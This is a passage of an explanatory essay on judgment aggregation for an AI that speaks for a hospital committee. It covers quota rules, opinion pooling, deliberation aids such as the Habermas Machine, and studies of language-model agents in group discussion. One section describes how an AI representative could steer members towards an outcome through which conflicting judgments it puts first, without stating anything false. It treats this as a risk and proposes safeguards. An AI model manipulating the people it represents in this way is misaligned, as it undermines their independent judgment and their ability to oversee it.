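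The program uses a maximum satisfiability solver, a standard tool that distinguishes between "hard" statements, which the answer must satisfy, and "soft" statements, which it may violate at a cost. For the hospital, the purchasing rule is hard. The three majority judgments are soft, and each one costs its margin:

- "The system is accurate" costs 3.
- "The hospital can afford it" costs 1.
- "The hospital should not buy it" costs 3.

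The solver finds the answer with the lowest penalty, 1, which violates only the second statement. The violated soft statements are exactly the overridden majorities, so the software can output "affordable, 4 to 3" along with the committee's position. The committee should decide whether the supplier also learns this.

To check for a tie, Conati and colleagues add a chosen proposition to the hard statements and run the search again to see whether the distance from the members' views increases. If the hospital's software adds "buy the system", the distance rises from 1 to 3, so no equally close position includes the purchase. If the distance had stayed at 1, there would have been a tie, and the representative should then apply the committee's tie-breaking rule before answering the supplier.

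## Speaking only where enough members agree

Under a supermajority rule, the AI representative affirms or denies a proposition only if the share of members who agree passes the same threshold, set above one half, so a closely divided question gets no answer. Suppose the hospital committee requires five votes out of seven. Five members consider the diagnostic system accurate and five oppose buying it, so the representative tells the supplier both. Four members consider the system affordable and three do not, so the representative takes no position on the cost, whereas the distance-based procedure overrode that majority of four.

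### How high the threshold must be

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation By Quota Rules*, worked out which thresholds guarantee consistency. These thresholds depend on *k*, the number of propositions in the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. On the hospital's agenda, this set contains "accurate", "affordable" and "do not buy", so *k* is 3. A committee can never contradict itself if it accepts only propositions that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept.

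To prove this, suppose the committee accepted all *k* propositions in such a set. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject each proposition, so those who reject at least one make up less than the whole committee. At least one member must then accept all *k*, which is impossible because each member is consistent. Smaller sets can have even fewer dissenters, so the largest set determines the threshold.

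Two thirds of seven is about 4.7, so the hospital needs five votes to accept a proposition, and at most two members reject each one it accepts. Any three accepted propositions therefore have at most six dissenters between them, which leaves at least one member who accepts all three. If the three conflicted, that member would have to accept a contradiction. A threshold of exactly two thirds would not be enough, because in the contract case two of the three judges support each of the three conflicting propositions.

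The threshold rises with the number of conditions in the purchasing rule.

| Conditions for buying | *k* | Share of members needed | Votes needed out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | More than 2/3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | More than 3/4 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | More than 4/5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | More than 5/6 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | More than 6/7 | 7 |

If the hospital added a third condition, such as having trained staff, the representative would have to stop calling the system accurate, even though nobody had changed their mind about its accuracy.

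### Statements that imply a minority view

The threshold guarantees only consistency. The supplier knows the purchasing rule, so it can infer that a hospital that finds the system accurate but still refuses it must consider it too expensive. Only three of the seven members think so, and they are also the only members who accept both of the representative's statements. The supplier may now lower a price that most of the committee found acceptable.

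The gap can also affect the decision itself. If five members agree that the system is accurate and five agree that it is affordable, as few as three may agree that it is both. The representative would then say that the system is accurate and that it is affordable, but be unable to say whether the hospital will buy it.

A committee could try to close the gap by accepting everything on the agenda that its accepted statements imply, a requirement known as deductive closure. *Judgment aggregation without full rationality* (Dietrich and List, 2006) keeps universal domain, independence and unanimity preservation from the canonical theorem but replaces collective rationality with deductive closure, so the committee's judgments need not be complete or consistent. It proves that if the agenda is path-connected and even-number negatable, the only rules that meet these four conditions are oligarchies,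 under which the committee accepts exactly what every member of a fixed group accepts. Each member of that group can therefore veto any statement. If the group has only one member, the rule is a dictatorship. If the rule must also treat all members alike, the group is the whole committee, and the representative may state only what every member accepts.

The proof differs from the dictatorship proof only in its last step. Without completeness, the committee can leave a question undecided when the core members disagree, so the core can contain more than one person.

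The hospital's agenda is not path-connected, so this version of the theorem does not cover it, but a second version by Dietrich and List does. The second version replaces independence with systematicity, and requires only that the agenda be even-number negatable and have a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. A hospital committee that wants deductive closure, equal treatment of members and the same criterion for every proposition can therefore use only the unanimity rule. No proposition on its agenda has all seven votes, so its representative would assert nothing.

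The committee can do better by using different criteria for "yes" and "no". Suppose it accepts *p*, *q* or *r* only if every member agrees, but accepts their negations by a simple majority. This rule satisfies all four of the theorem's conditions on the hospital's agenda and treats the members equally. The representative would decline the purchase and take no position on accuracy or cost, as it would under the conclusion-based procedure. But a single member could prevent the committee from ever agreeing to buy.

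### The case for leaving questions open

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who proved the first oligarchy result of this kind, called completeness a "strong and unnatural assumption". People often have no view on a question, and a committee need not have one either. If four members consider a price affordable and three do not, "the committee considers it affordable" suggests an agreement that does not exist. An outsider who relies on that sentence cannot tell that one changed vote would reverse it. With a threshold of five, at least three members would have to change their minds before the representative switched from "accurate" to "inaccurate".

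Philosophers of language have defended a similar kind of silence. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, describe a nineteenth-century New York court case about whether whale oil was a kind of fish oil. It was if "fish" meant any sea creature, but not if the word had its scientific meaning. According to supervaluationism, a sentence is true overall only if it is true on every admissible interpretation, and false overall only if it is false on every one. If both meanings of "fish" are admissible, "whale oil is fish oil" is neither true nor false overall. On this model, a divided committee has no view of its own about the cost, so it hides nothing by staying silent.

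But the comparison supports requiring unanimity rather than a smaller supermajority. List and colleagues note that among supermajority rules, only a threshold of 100 per cent guarantees deductive closure, and supervaluationism uses that threshold. Two members of the hospital committee think the system is inaccurate, so "the committee considers it accurate" also overstates the agreement, though by less. Someone who objects to every such overstatement should want unanimity. A threshold of five votes is easier to defend as a way to make the committee's statements consistent and stable.

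### When the decision cannot wait

Silence about the purchase has consequences, though silence about a reason may be harmless. Suppose four members want to buy the system, three do not, and the supplier's offer expires on Friday. The representative has no decision to communicate, so the offer lapses. The three opponents get what they want without anyone having to give a reason. List thinks supermajority rules may suit bodies with a strong habit of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, but warns that they risk stalemate and let small minorities block any judgment. He also points out that the questions on an agenda are often the ones that have to be settled.

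With a threshold of five for everything, the hospital committee leaves the purchase open in 3,780 of its 16,384 possible profiles, or about 23 per cent. It answers all three questions in only 2,734, or about 17 per cent.

Setting different thresholds for different propositions reduces this drawback, and the rules that Dietrich and List study allow it. To avoid contradiction, a seven-member committee can tolerate at most six dissenters in total across "accurate", "affordable" and "do not buy". It could decide the purchase by simple majority, which tolerates three dissenters, and require five votes to call the system accurate and six to call it affordable. Simple majorities would be enough for "inaccurate" and "unaffordable". The committee would then always decide whether to buy and never contradict itself. If it bought the system, most members would accept each criterion, because everyone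 who wants to buy accepts both.

A refusal could still imply a reason that most members reject. With these thresholds, the representative again says "accurate" and "do not buy", so the supplier could infer that the price was the problem. If accuracy needed six votes and affordability five, the representative would say only "do not buy", and the supplier could not infer this. Whoever sets the thresholds can therefore influence what the supplier concludes, so the committee should fix them before anyone knows the votes.

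### Stating degrees of confidence

A committee could also avoid yes-or-no statements and report how confident it is. The simplest method is linear pooling, in which the committee's probability for any event *A* is a weighted average of the members' probabilities:

P(*A*) = *w*₁P₁(*A*) + *w*₂P₂(*A*) + … + *w*ₙPₙ(*A*).

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose the hospital committee gives each member a weight of one seventh, and all seven think that accuracy and affordability are independent. Each member then multiplies the two probabilities to get the chance that the system meets both criteria.

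| Members | Accurate | Affordable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who would buy | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Three who object to the cost | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Two who object to the accuracy | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Average | 70% | 60% | 36% |

A representative could report all three averages without contradiction. The statistician Kevin McConway showed in 1981 that, if there are at least three possible outcomes, averaging is the only method under which the pooled probability of each event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event and is zero whenever all of theirs are.

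A single cut-off can still lead to the same contradiction. If the committee accepts whatever is more likely than not, it accepts that the system is accurate, that the system is affordable, and that the system is not both. A cut-off above two thirds prevents this, for the same reason as before, but then the committee accepts only that the system is accurate. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) proves that, under the same conditions on the agenda, the oligarchy result also holds for rules that turn members' probabilities into a group's yes-or-no beliefs.

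Averaging also distorts the members' views of how events are linked. The first two averages multiply to 42 per cent, but the average for both events together is 36 per cent. Accuracy and affordability are therefore linked in the pooled figures, although every member treats them as independent. Suppose a new trial proves that the system is accurate. No member has a reason to change their view of the cost, so the average for "affordable" stays at 60 per cent. But if the representative updates the pooled figures itself, it divides 36 by 70 and reports about 51 per cent.

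*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) surveys the main alternatives. Geometric pooling multiplies the members' probabilities for each possible outcome, takes the *n*th root for *n* members (here the seventh) and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. It avoids both problems in this example and gives about 76 per cent for accuracy, 66 per cent for affordability and just over 50 per cent for both. A hospital that buys if the system is more likely than not to meet both criteria would therefore refuse under linear pooling and buy under geometric pooling. But geometric pooling also allows a kind of veto, because if a single member considers an outcome impossible, its pooled probability is zero.

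A committee could also pool only its probabilities for the basic events and use the results to limit the probabilities of other events, as Dietrich and List propose in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (2014). In the hospital's case, if the pooled probabilities are 70 per cent for accuracy and 60 per cent for affordability, the probability of having both could be anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent. To choose a figure in that range, the committee would still need a view on how the two are connected.

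Pooled figures can mislead the supplier too. "The committee is 70 per cent confident that the system is accurate" suggests that all the members have moderate doubts, when five are nearly sure that it is accurate and two are fairly sure that it is not. Probabilities are most useful inside the committee, where members can weigh the chance of a bad purchase against its cost.

### Joint reports that some authors reject

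Consistency arguably matters for actions but not for reports. The hospital cannot both buy the system and refuse it, but a document can state the majority view on each point and leave readers to deal with any conflict. Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017) defend part of this idea in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*. They distinguish what a research group believes from what it publishes, and argue that a claim belongs in a joint paper if most of the authors accept it. Scientists may therefore sign papers that contain claims they reject.

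Bright and colleagues derive their rule from norms that scientists already endorse. Arguments should count regardless of who makes them, which supports anonymity, and every claim should face the same scrutiny, which supports systematicity. Critics may also hold a paper to its logical consequences, so Bright and colleagues require deductive closure. That requirement excludes every supermajority rule short of unanimity, and they consider unanimity unrealistic for large collaborations. For example, when about 600 physicists at Fermilab had evidence that some interpreted as a sign of unknown particles, nearly a third refused to sign the resulting paper.

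But Bright and colleagues say that coauthors should publish nothing if their majority views conflict or fail to include what they imply. Under this rule, the hospital's representative would have no report to give. Since the committee has an odd number of members, the rule allows a full report whenever the majority views are consistent, which happens in about 82 per cent of the committee's possible profiles. Requiring five votes for every judgment allows a full report in only 17 per cent of profiles, but usually allows a partial one in the rest.

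Physicists accept major theories that contradict each other, which could be used to defend contradictory reports. Bright and colleagues reply that those theories appear in different papers, and that each paper still has to be consistent. An AI representative could not defend contradictory emails by treating each one as a separate document, because they all state one committee's position on one purchase, and the supplier would read them that way.

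Including every view works when the views are compatible. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis, 2026) studies rules that put an object into every category chosen by at least one member of a fixed group. If one member files an urban-greening project under biodiversity and another under climate, the project can appear under both. This approach would not work for the judgments about the hospital's system, because the system cannot be both affordable and unaffordable at the same price.

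An AI that only reports can avoid the conflict by giving the vote counts, but how much of the voting it should reveal is a separate question. If it speaks in the committee's name, even a consistent report may include claims that some members reject. Bright and colleagues leave open whether signing such claims violates a norm of honesty. Scientists can read the draft and take their names off it, but committee members cannot do this when their representative answers emails within seconds. They therefore need to agree beforehand to let it state positions they do not share.

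## Returning the conflict to the members for revision

The premise-based, conclusion-based, distance-based and supermajority procedures treat the members' votes as final. The hospital committee could instead treat them as provisional. Before answering the supplier, its AI representative would show the members which majority judgments conflict and ask them to reconsider. This approach gives up universal domain and relies on the members to change their votes enough to make the majority judgments consistent.

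### Why the members should settle it

When the committee's three majority judgments conflict, at least one must be mistaken, which gives the members a reason to reconsider. No member could have noticed this from their own judgments alone, because those are consistent. A formula can choose which majority to override, but it gives no reason to think that majority is wrong.

Dietrich and List describe a climate panel whose members could learn from each other in this way. Three experts judge a forecast that greenhouse gas concentrations will pass a certain level by 2050, a conditional claim that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, and the conclusion that it will be ice-free. One expert accepts all three, one accepts only the forecast, and one accepts only the conditional claim. Majorities therefore accept the forecast and the conditional claim but reject the conclusion. The two experts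 who reject the conclusion each accept the claim that the other doubts. If examining the evidence persuades the expert who doubts the forecast to accept it, and that expert still accepts the conditional claim, they must also accept the conclusion, which makes the panel's majorities consistent.

Many political theorists would expect a committee to return a conflict to its members for revision anyway. List (2017) points out in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* that normative political theorists widely accept that democratic decisions require reasoned discussion as well as voting, while formal theorists have paid more attention to how votes combine.

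The representative's role is mostly clerical. It checks the majority judgments against the purchasing rule and, if they conflict, looks for a minimally inconsistent set among them. A committee with thirty questions on its agenda might then have to discuss only three statements. The representative can also calculate how many members would have to change their minds for each way of resolving the conflict.

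| Change that would end the conflict | Fewest members who must change | Resulting position |
|---|---|---|
| Members who think the system affordable decide it is too expensive | 1 | Accurate, not affordable, do not buy |
| Members who think the system accurate decide it is not | 2 | Not accurate, affordable, do not buy |
| Opponents of the purchase drop their objection | 2 | Accurate, affordable, buy |

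### When discussion can help without unanimity

The members don't have to agree about everything. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, found that majority judgments are consistent, however divided the group is, if they meet a condition he calls unidimensional alignment. The members' judgments meet it if the members can be arranged in a single line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all to the left or all to the right of those who reject it.

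The hospital committee's members cannot form such a line. The two who would buy the system agree with one group of opponents about accuracy and with the other about affordability, so they would have to stand between the two groups, with opponents of the purchase on both sides.

Suppose that after discussion, the two members who doubt the system's accuracy decide that it is also too expensive. The members can now line up from most to least favourable.

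| | Members 1 and 2 | Members 3, 4 and 5 | Members 6 and 7 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, 5 to 2 |
| Affordable? | Yes | No | No | No, 5 to 2 |
| Buy? | Yes | No | No | No, 5 to 2 |

Member 4, in the middle, is on the winning side of every vote. The supporters of any proposition fill one end of the line and its opponents fill the other, so whichever side has more than half the members must include the middle one. The majority judgments are therefore the same as the middle member's, which are consistent. In a committee with an even number of members, majorities accept whatever both middle members accept, and only tied questions stay open. List also proves that on such profiles, majority voting is the only rule that satisfies anonymity and systematicity, gives consistent judgments that include whatever follows from them, and leaves only ties open.

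In his own example, five members also vote on the rule that connects the reasons to the decision, and one rejects it. The members can still be lined up in order, so their majority judgments are consistent. On an agenda like this, the canonical theorem would allow only dictatorships if the aggregation rule had to work for every profile of judgments.

On the hospital's agenda, the members can line up if and only if at least one of three positions has no supporters: buying the system, objecting only to its cost, or objecting only to its accuracy. Agreement on a single criterion is enough. If a new trial convinced all seven members that the system is accurate, they could still disagree about the cost. The committee would then find the system affordable and buy it, both by 4 to 3.

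Alignment is sufficient for consistent majorities but not necessary. It holds in 6,178 of the committee's 16,384 possible profiles, or about 38 per cent, while the majorities are consistent in about 82 per cent. If one member changed their mind about the cost, the hospital's conflict would end even if the members were still not aligned.

### Whether discussion produces such an order

The evidence comes from a similar condition on rankings, called single-peakedness. A group's rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed in one left-to-right order so that each person likes options less the further they are to either side of that person's favourite. Majority preferences then cannot form the kind of cycle Condorcet described.

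In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested whether discussion brings people closer to this condition. They used data from deliberative polls, in which researchers interview a random sample of the public, bring its members together for a weekend, and interview them again at the end. Over the weekend, participants talk in small moderated groups and question competing experts. For each poll, List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single left-to-right order.

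That share rose after deliberation, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed, from what they knew at the end, to have learned the most. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase, so the rise was not just due to people coming to favor the same option.

List and colleagues attribute this to "meta-agreement", or agreement on what the choice is about. People discussing energy may come to see it as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness. They then place coal at one end, wind at the other and natural gas in between, but still disagree about which to choose. Participants may also reach an orderly pattern of rankings with less thought, by copying politicians they identify with.

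The hospital committee has less reason to expect such an order. In the energy example, the cheap options are the dirty ones, so a single ordering can reflect both cost and pollution. But a diagnostic system's price doesn't indicate its accuracy, and members who have doubts about one may have none about the other. The committee may also have argued about the purchase for months, and the polls suggest that further discussion adds less on issues people have already considered at length. The polls also measured rankings, so they are only indirect evidence about yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions.

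### How the Habermas Machine works

An AI system can also take part in the discussion. The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements that a divided group might endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), built it from two fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. A typical group had five people, who went through these steps for each question:

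1. Each participant spends five minutes writing a private opinion, with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. One model writes many candidate group statements based on the opinions.
3. The other model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and its design prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
4. The participants rate and rank the statements that the system returns, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
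5. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The participants rank these too, and then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Each question took about 15 minutes. Participants saw only the statements, which they knew an algorithm had written, and never each other's opinions or critiques.

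### What happened when people used it

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. In 75 groups, one member was trained as a mediator and received a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and in this comparison neither they nor the machine revised their statements after critiques.

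Criticism improved the drafts. Participants chose the revised statement over the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. To test whether they simply preferred whatever came later, Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher than those that did not.

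The groups also became less divided. In one of the three main samples, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent, and the other two samples showed similar shifts. In a separate experiment, participants read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their level of agreement did not change.

Members' criticism gave minority opinions slightly more than their proportional weight in the revised statements, but the majority side gained members more often than the minority side did. To measure this weight, the researchers converted opinions and statements into numerical vectors and placed each on a line from "disagree" to "agree". In divided groups, the minority made up 29 per cent of the members on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The majority side gained members in 29 to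 32 per cent of divided rounds, and the minority side in 20 to 26 per cent. Outside raters saw no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether their statements included the minority's view.

Tessler and colleagues then recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics, and had every group discuss the same nine questions. The groups' views tended to move in the same direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent, but views on Brexit did not move.

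These results are encouraging but incomplete for a committee with contradictory majorities. The machine searches for a text that people will endorse, but it does not check whether their judgments on connected propositions are consistent. All seven members of the hospital committee might endorse a statement that the system is promising but that the hospital must watch its budget, without changing their votes on accuracy, affordability or the purchase. After the last draft, the committee would have to vote again on those three propositions, and its representative would have to check the new votes for consistency.

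Flechtner (2026) makes a related criticism in *The Deliberative Deficit*, which is that high rankings show that participants like a statement, but not whether they reached common ground by considering each other's reasons or whether the system found wording that offended nobody. Flechtner does not call the result wrong, but suggests testing the machine with the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure that political scientists have used on citizens' assemblies. For each pair of participants, it compares how far they agree about the relevant considerations with how far they agree about policies. The score is high if the two levels of agreement match, even when the participants disagree about both. This comes closer to what the hospital committee needs, because its reasons do not fit its decision.

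### Whether simulated members can do the revising

Committee members are busy, and a representative might have to resolve a conflict overnight. One shortcut is to give each member an AI agent that knows their views and let the agents do the revising.

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues, 2025) tested one step of this. Using Habermas Machine records covering 2,290 participants and 1,662 discussions, the researchers trained models to write the critique that a particular participant would have written. The models received the question, that person's opinion and the draft statement. The researchers kept 462 participants out of the training data for testing.

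Jarrett and colleagues propose that a digital representative represents a person well if putting it in their place leaves the expected outcome equally good for the participants. It does not have to copy the person's words. To test their models by this standard, the researchers replaced real critiques with simulated ones, had the mediator write a new revised statement, and estimated how much each participant would agree with it. Estimated agreement fell markedly with untrained models but little or not at all with trained ones, even when the trained models replaced every participant.

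The smaller of the two trained models still missed things. One participant supported a tax on wealth but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller model's critique only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance. The critique from the larger model, which had 30 billion parameters, included the participant's worry.

Replacing a single participant made little difference to the revised statement, even when the substitute was poor. Jarrett and colleagues suggest this is because the mediator tends to ignore critiques unlike the rest. If so, a lone dissenter on a committee could have a bad digital representative and nobody would notice from the outcome. Models did all the scoring, and the researchers intended their agents for simulations, not as substitutes for accountable people. Revision also requires an agent to change its mind when the person would, and the researchers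 did not test this.

Later studies suggest that agents change their minds too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 recorded discussions of a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao replaced each participant with an agent that started from that person's first answer. Many participants never spoke, which makes consensus hard to measure, so the fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone spoke.

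| Groups | Share that ended in full agreement |
|---|---|
| People | 51.1% |
| Agents in chat mode | 85.2% |
| Agents in reasoning mode | 95.6% |

Agreement among the agents was weak evidence that they were right. When Shao reworded the puzzle so that the models could not rely on its well-known answer, 98.7 per cent of all the reasoning-mode groups agreed, and 74 per cent of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer. If agents like these revised the hospital committee's judgments, they would probably end the conflict even if the members would not have.

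Agents can also lose evidence while they talk. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the background to 1,754 ethical and news questions into single facts and marked those that could change someone's judgment. They gave each agent some of the facts and a starting position, then let the agents discuss for three rounds. The agents' positions converged during the discussion, and by the end between 21.7 and 72.4 per cent of the marked facts had disappeared from every agent's statements, depending on the model and on which agents could talk to each other.

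Discussion caused much of this loss. On the news questions, GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8 per cent of the important facts when they all talked to each other, compared with 19.2 per cent over three rounds without contact. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but did little to preserve the facts. A group of models from three companies kept 59.8 per cent of the important facts, while a group of three different OpenAI models kept 35.7 per cent. For the hospital, the lost fact might be the one result that led two members to doubt the system's accuracy.

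Flechtner studied agents without assigned views in 1,980 runs, each with five agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. A third of the runs had no discussion and served as a baseline. The agents were polite and gave reasons about as well as people do, but their starting views were only about a third as diverse as those of the human participants. They therefore had little to reconcile, and discussion moved them slightly further apart. In a smaller test of 60 runs, agents received profiles based on real participants' answers. Their starting views were more diverse than people's, but discussion did not improve the fit between their reasons and their policies.

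Discussion between models can still help with questions of fact. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answer separately and then discuss until they agreed. The tasks were to count disks in a jar, judge 100 research papers, spot sabotage by an AI agent, and forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. On all four tasks, the agreed answers had smaller errors than the average of the models' first answers.

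The gain depended on using different models. Discussion among three copies of one model brought no improvement on the two tasks where the researchers tested it. The best single model still beat the mixed group on three of the four tasks, but which model was best varied by task, and nobody could have known beforehand which one to trust. The hospital committee could reasonably ask several different models to examine the evidence on accuracy and give their findings to the members, who would consider them when making their own revisions.

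All these studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the sizes of the effects may have changed.

### Delay

Revision takes time, and the supplier's offer may expire on Friday. The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds and completes a full round in about 15 minutes, but its participants were all online at once. A committee of clinicians and managers might need a week. Until it finishes, its representative can only tell the supplier that the committee has not reached a position.

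As under a supermajority rule, waiting favours the opponents of the purchase, so they have little reason to reconsider. A second vote can also end in the same contradiction as the first, because members may reconsider honestly and still produce inconsistent majorities. The committee therefore needs a limit on the number of rounds and a fallback procedure, and it should choose both before anyone votes.

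The fallback then affects how members revise their judgments. If the committee will use the premise-based procedure on Friday, everyone can work out that the hospital will buy the system unless someone changes their vote on affordability. The two members who object only to the accuracy could stop the purchase by also voting that it costs too much. The other members couldn't tell whether those two had really changed their minds.

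### Pressure to conform

Asking members to reconsider puts pressure on them. The hospital's conflict would end if one of the four members who think the system affordable changed their mind, so attention will fall on those four. If the representative named them, or wrote to them alone, they might give in to keep the peace. The committee would then have consistent majorities but would have learned nothing about the price.

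The Habermas Machine reduces this pressure by keeping opinions and critiques private. Even so, majorities gained members more often than minorities did. Some of this shift may be legitimate persuasion, but the experiments cannot separate that from a wish to fit in. Privacy is also harder to keep in a committee of seven colleagues, who may guess who wrote what.

The representative can at least send everyone the same message, give the vote counts without names, and make it as easy to keep a judgment as to change it. It could also ask members who change a judgment to say what evidence persuaded them. If a member writes "the maintenance contract costs more than I thought," the others can check that claim.

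### An AI that steers through its drafts

Whoever writes the drafts may influence where the members end up. Tessler and colleagues looked for this effect. Members of groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority's side were not measurably more likely to move that way. In the sample that matched the UK population, statements that leaned towards "agree" did not significantly predict a shift towards agreement either.

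These tests relied on chance differences between drafts that nobody had slanted on purpose, so they are weak evidence about an AI whose operator wants a particular result. They also measured which side a statement took, but a draft can steer people in other ways, such as by leaving out an inconvenient fact.

In the hospital's case, a little steering might be enough to decide the result. If the representative opened with the evidence on cost, it would have to persuade only one of four members for the committee to refuse the purchase. For the committee to approve it, the representative would have to change the minds of two of the five opponents. It could favour either result without writing anything false, just by choosing which of the three clashing judgments the members discussed first.

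Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that groups should use AI summaries of their views to guide reflection and should not treat them as binding. They worry that people will rely on the summaries too much and mistake them for the group's judgment. A committee can follow this advice by voting on the original propositions, in wording it fixed beforehand, and never on the AI's prose. It can also require the representative to present all three conflicting judgments together, with the evidence members gave on each side, and to keep every draft so members can check what the representative left out.

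## Which procedures find the truth and which reward misreporting

If the committee's majority judgments still contradict each other after discussion, its AI representative needs another procedure for combining them. When the possible procedures lead to different results, the committee would want to know which is more likely to be right and which give members a reason to lie.

### How often the procedures disagree

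The earlier figure of 18 per cent for a committee of seven is based on treating every possible profile as equally likely, as if the members answered at random. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, use a less artificial model, in which an adversary chooses a probability distribution for each member from a fixed set. The members' underlying views can therefore be related in any way, and only the random variation around those views is independent.

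Liu and Xia prove that, as the number of members *n* grows, the highest and lowest chances of conflict the adversary can produce each follow one of four patterns. Each chance is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, or never approaches zero. When a decision depends on two conditions and at least three members vote by majority, as at the hospital, each chance either shrinks exponentially or never approaches zero.

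In one of their distributions, each member has a 70 per cent chance of accepting accuracy, affordability and the purchase, and a 10 per cent chance of holding each of the other three consistent positions. About 80 per cent of a large group will then accept each criterion and 70 per cent will want to buy, and the chance of a conflict falls exponentially as the group grows. In another, 32 per cent want to buy, 32 per cent object only to the cost, 32 per cent object only to the accuracy and 4 per cent object to both. Each criterion then has 64 per cent support but the purchase has only 32 per cent, so a conflict is almost certain in a large group.

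Real counts are scarce because many bodies that vote on connected questions keep their records private. The best ones come from the US Supreme Court. Cohen, in *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox*, reports that scholars had found roughly twenty cases in the Court's history, and adds eleven they had missed or misclassified. Hitt, in *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy*, found 146 from 1946 to 2010 alone. He first picked out decisions that had no majority opinion and either raised several legal issues or split the justices in a way that no single left-to-right line could explain. Law students then read the opinions and tabulated the votes.

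One of the best-known cases is *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater* (1949), about whether a company from the District of Columbia could sue a Virginia business in federal court. Two justices thought the Constitution itself allowed the suit, and three others thought Congress could allow it. The justices rejected the first ground by 7 to 2 and the second by 6 to 3, but the company won by 5 to 4 because all five voted in its favor.

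Hitt's 146 cases are about 2 per cent of the 7,417 precedents he analysed, far below the share in the random model. The justices' views are often aligned, and many cases depend on one issue. Paradoxes were much more common in some important cases, making up about 11 per cent of the decisions that struck down federal legislation. Other things being equal, federal district courts followed paradoxical precedents about 46 per cent less often than other precedents.

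The Court can also avoid conflicts by choosing its cases. Hitt's *Inconsistency and Indecision in the United States Supreme Court* links a fall in such rulings to institutional changes that coincided with a smaller caseload. The hospital committee cannot decline the question it was appointed to answer. To learn how often conflicts arise, it would have to record every member's full set of judgments for every decision, including those without a conflict.

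### Seven members who are each right 70 per cent of the time

Suppose that each of the seven members has a 70 per cent chance of judging each criterion correctly, whether or not the system meets it, and that all fourteen judgments are independent. The chance that at least four members judge a given criterion correctly is

35(0.7)⁴(0.3)³ + 21(0.7)⁵(0.3)² + 7(0.7)⁶(0.3) + (0.7)⁷ ≈ 0.874.

If the system meets both criteria, the hospital should buy it. The premise-based procedure reaches that decision when the majority is right on each criterion, which has a probability of 0.874² ≈ 0.76. A member favours the purchase only if they judge both criteria correctly, which has a probability of 0.7² = 0.49, so the chance that at least four of seven members favour it is about 0.48.

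If the system meets exactly one criterion, the hospital should refuse. The premise-based procedure goes wrong only if the majority is right about the criterion that the system meets and wrong about the other. The probability of this is 0.874 × 0.126 ≈ 0.11, so the procedure is right about 89% of the time. A single member wrongly favours the purchase with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. At least four members do so only about 4% of the time, so the conclusion-based procedure is right about 96% of the time.

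The distance-based procedure behaves much more like a vote on the purchase. If ties are broken by following the majority on the purchase, the committee buys in only two cases: when most members want to buy, and when three members want to buy, two object only to the cost, and two object only to the accuracy.

| The system meets | Premise-based | Conclusion-based | Distance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
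| Both criteria | 76% | 48% | 53% |
| Exactly one | 89% | 96% | 96% |
| Neither | 98% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

So the premise-based procedure is better at recognising a good system, and the other two are better at rejecting a bad one. Which procedure is right more often depends on how common good systems are. The next table assumes that meeting one criterion makes a system neither more nor less likely to meet the other.

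| Chance of meeting each criterion | Premise-based | Conclusion-based | Distance-based | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92% | 94% | 94% | 91% |
| 50% | 88% | 85% | 86% | 75% |
| 70% | 84% | 73% | 75% | 51% |

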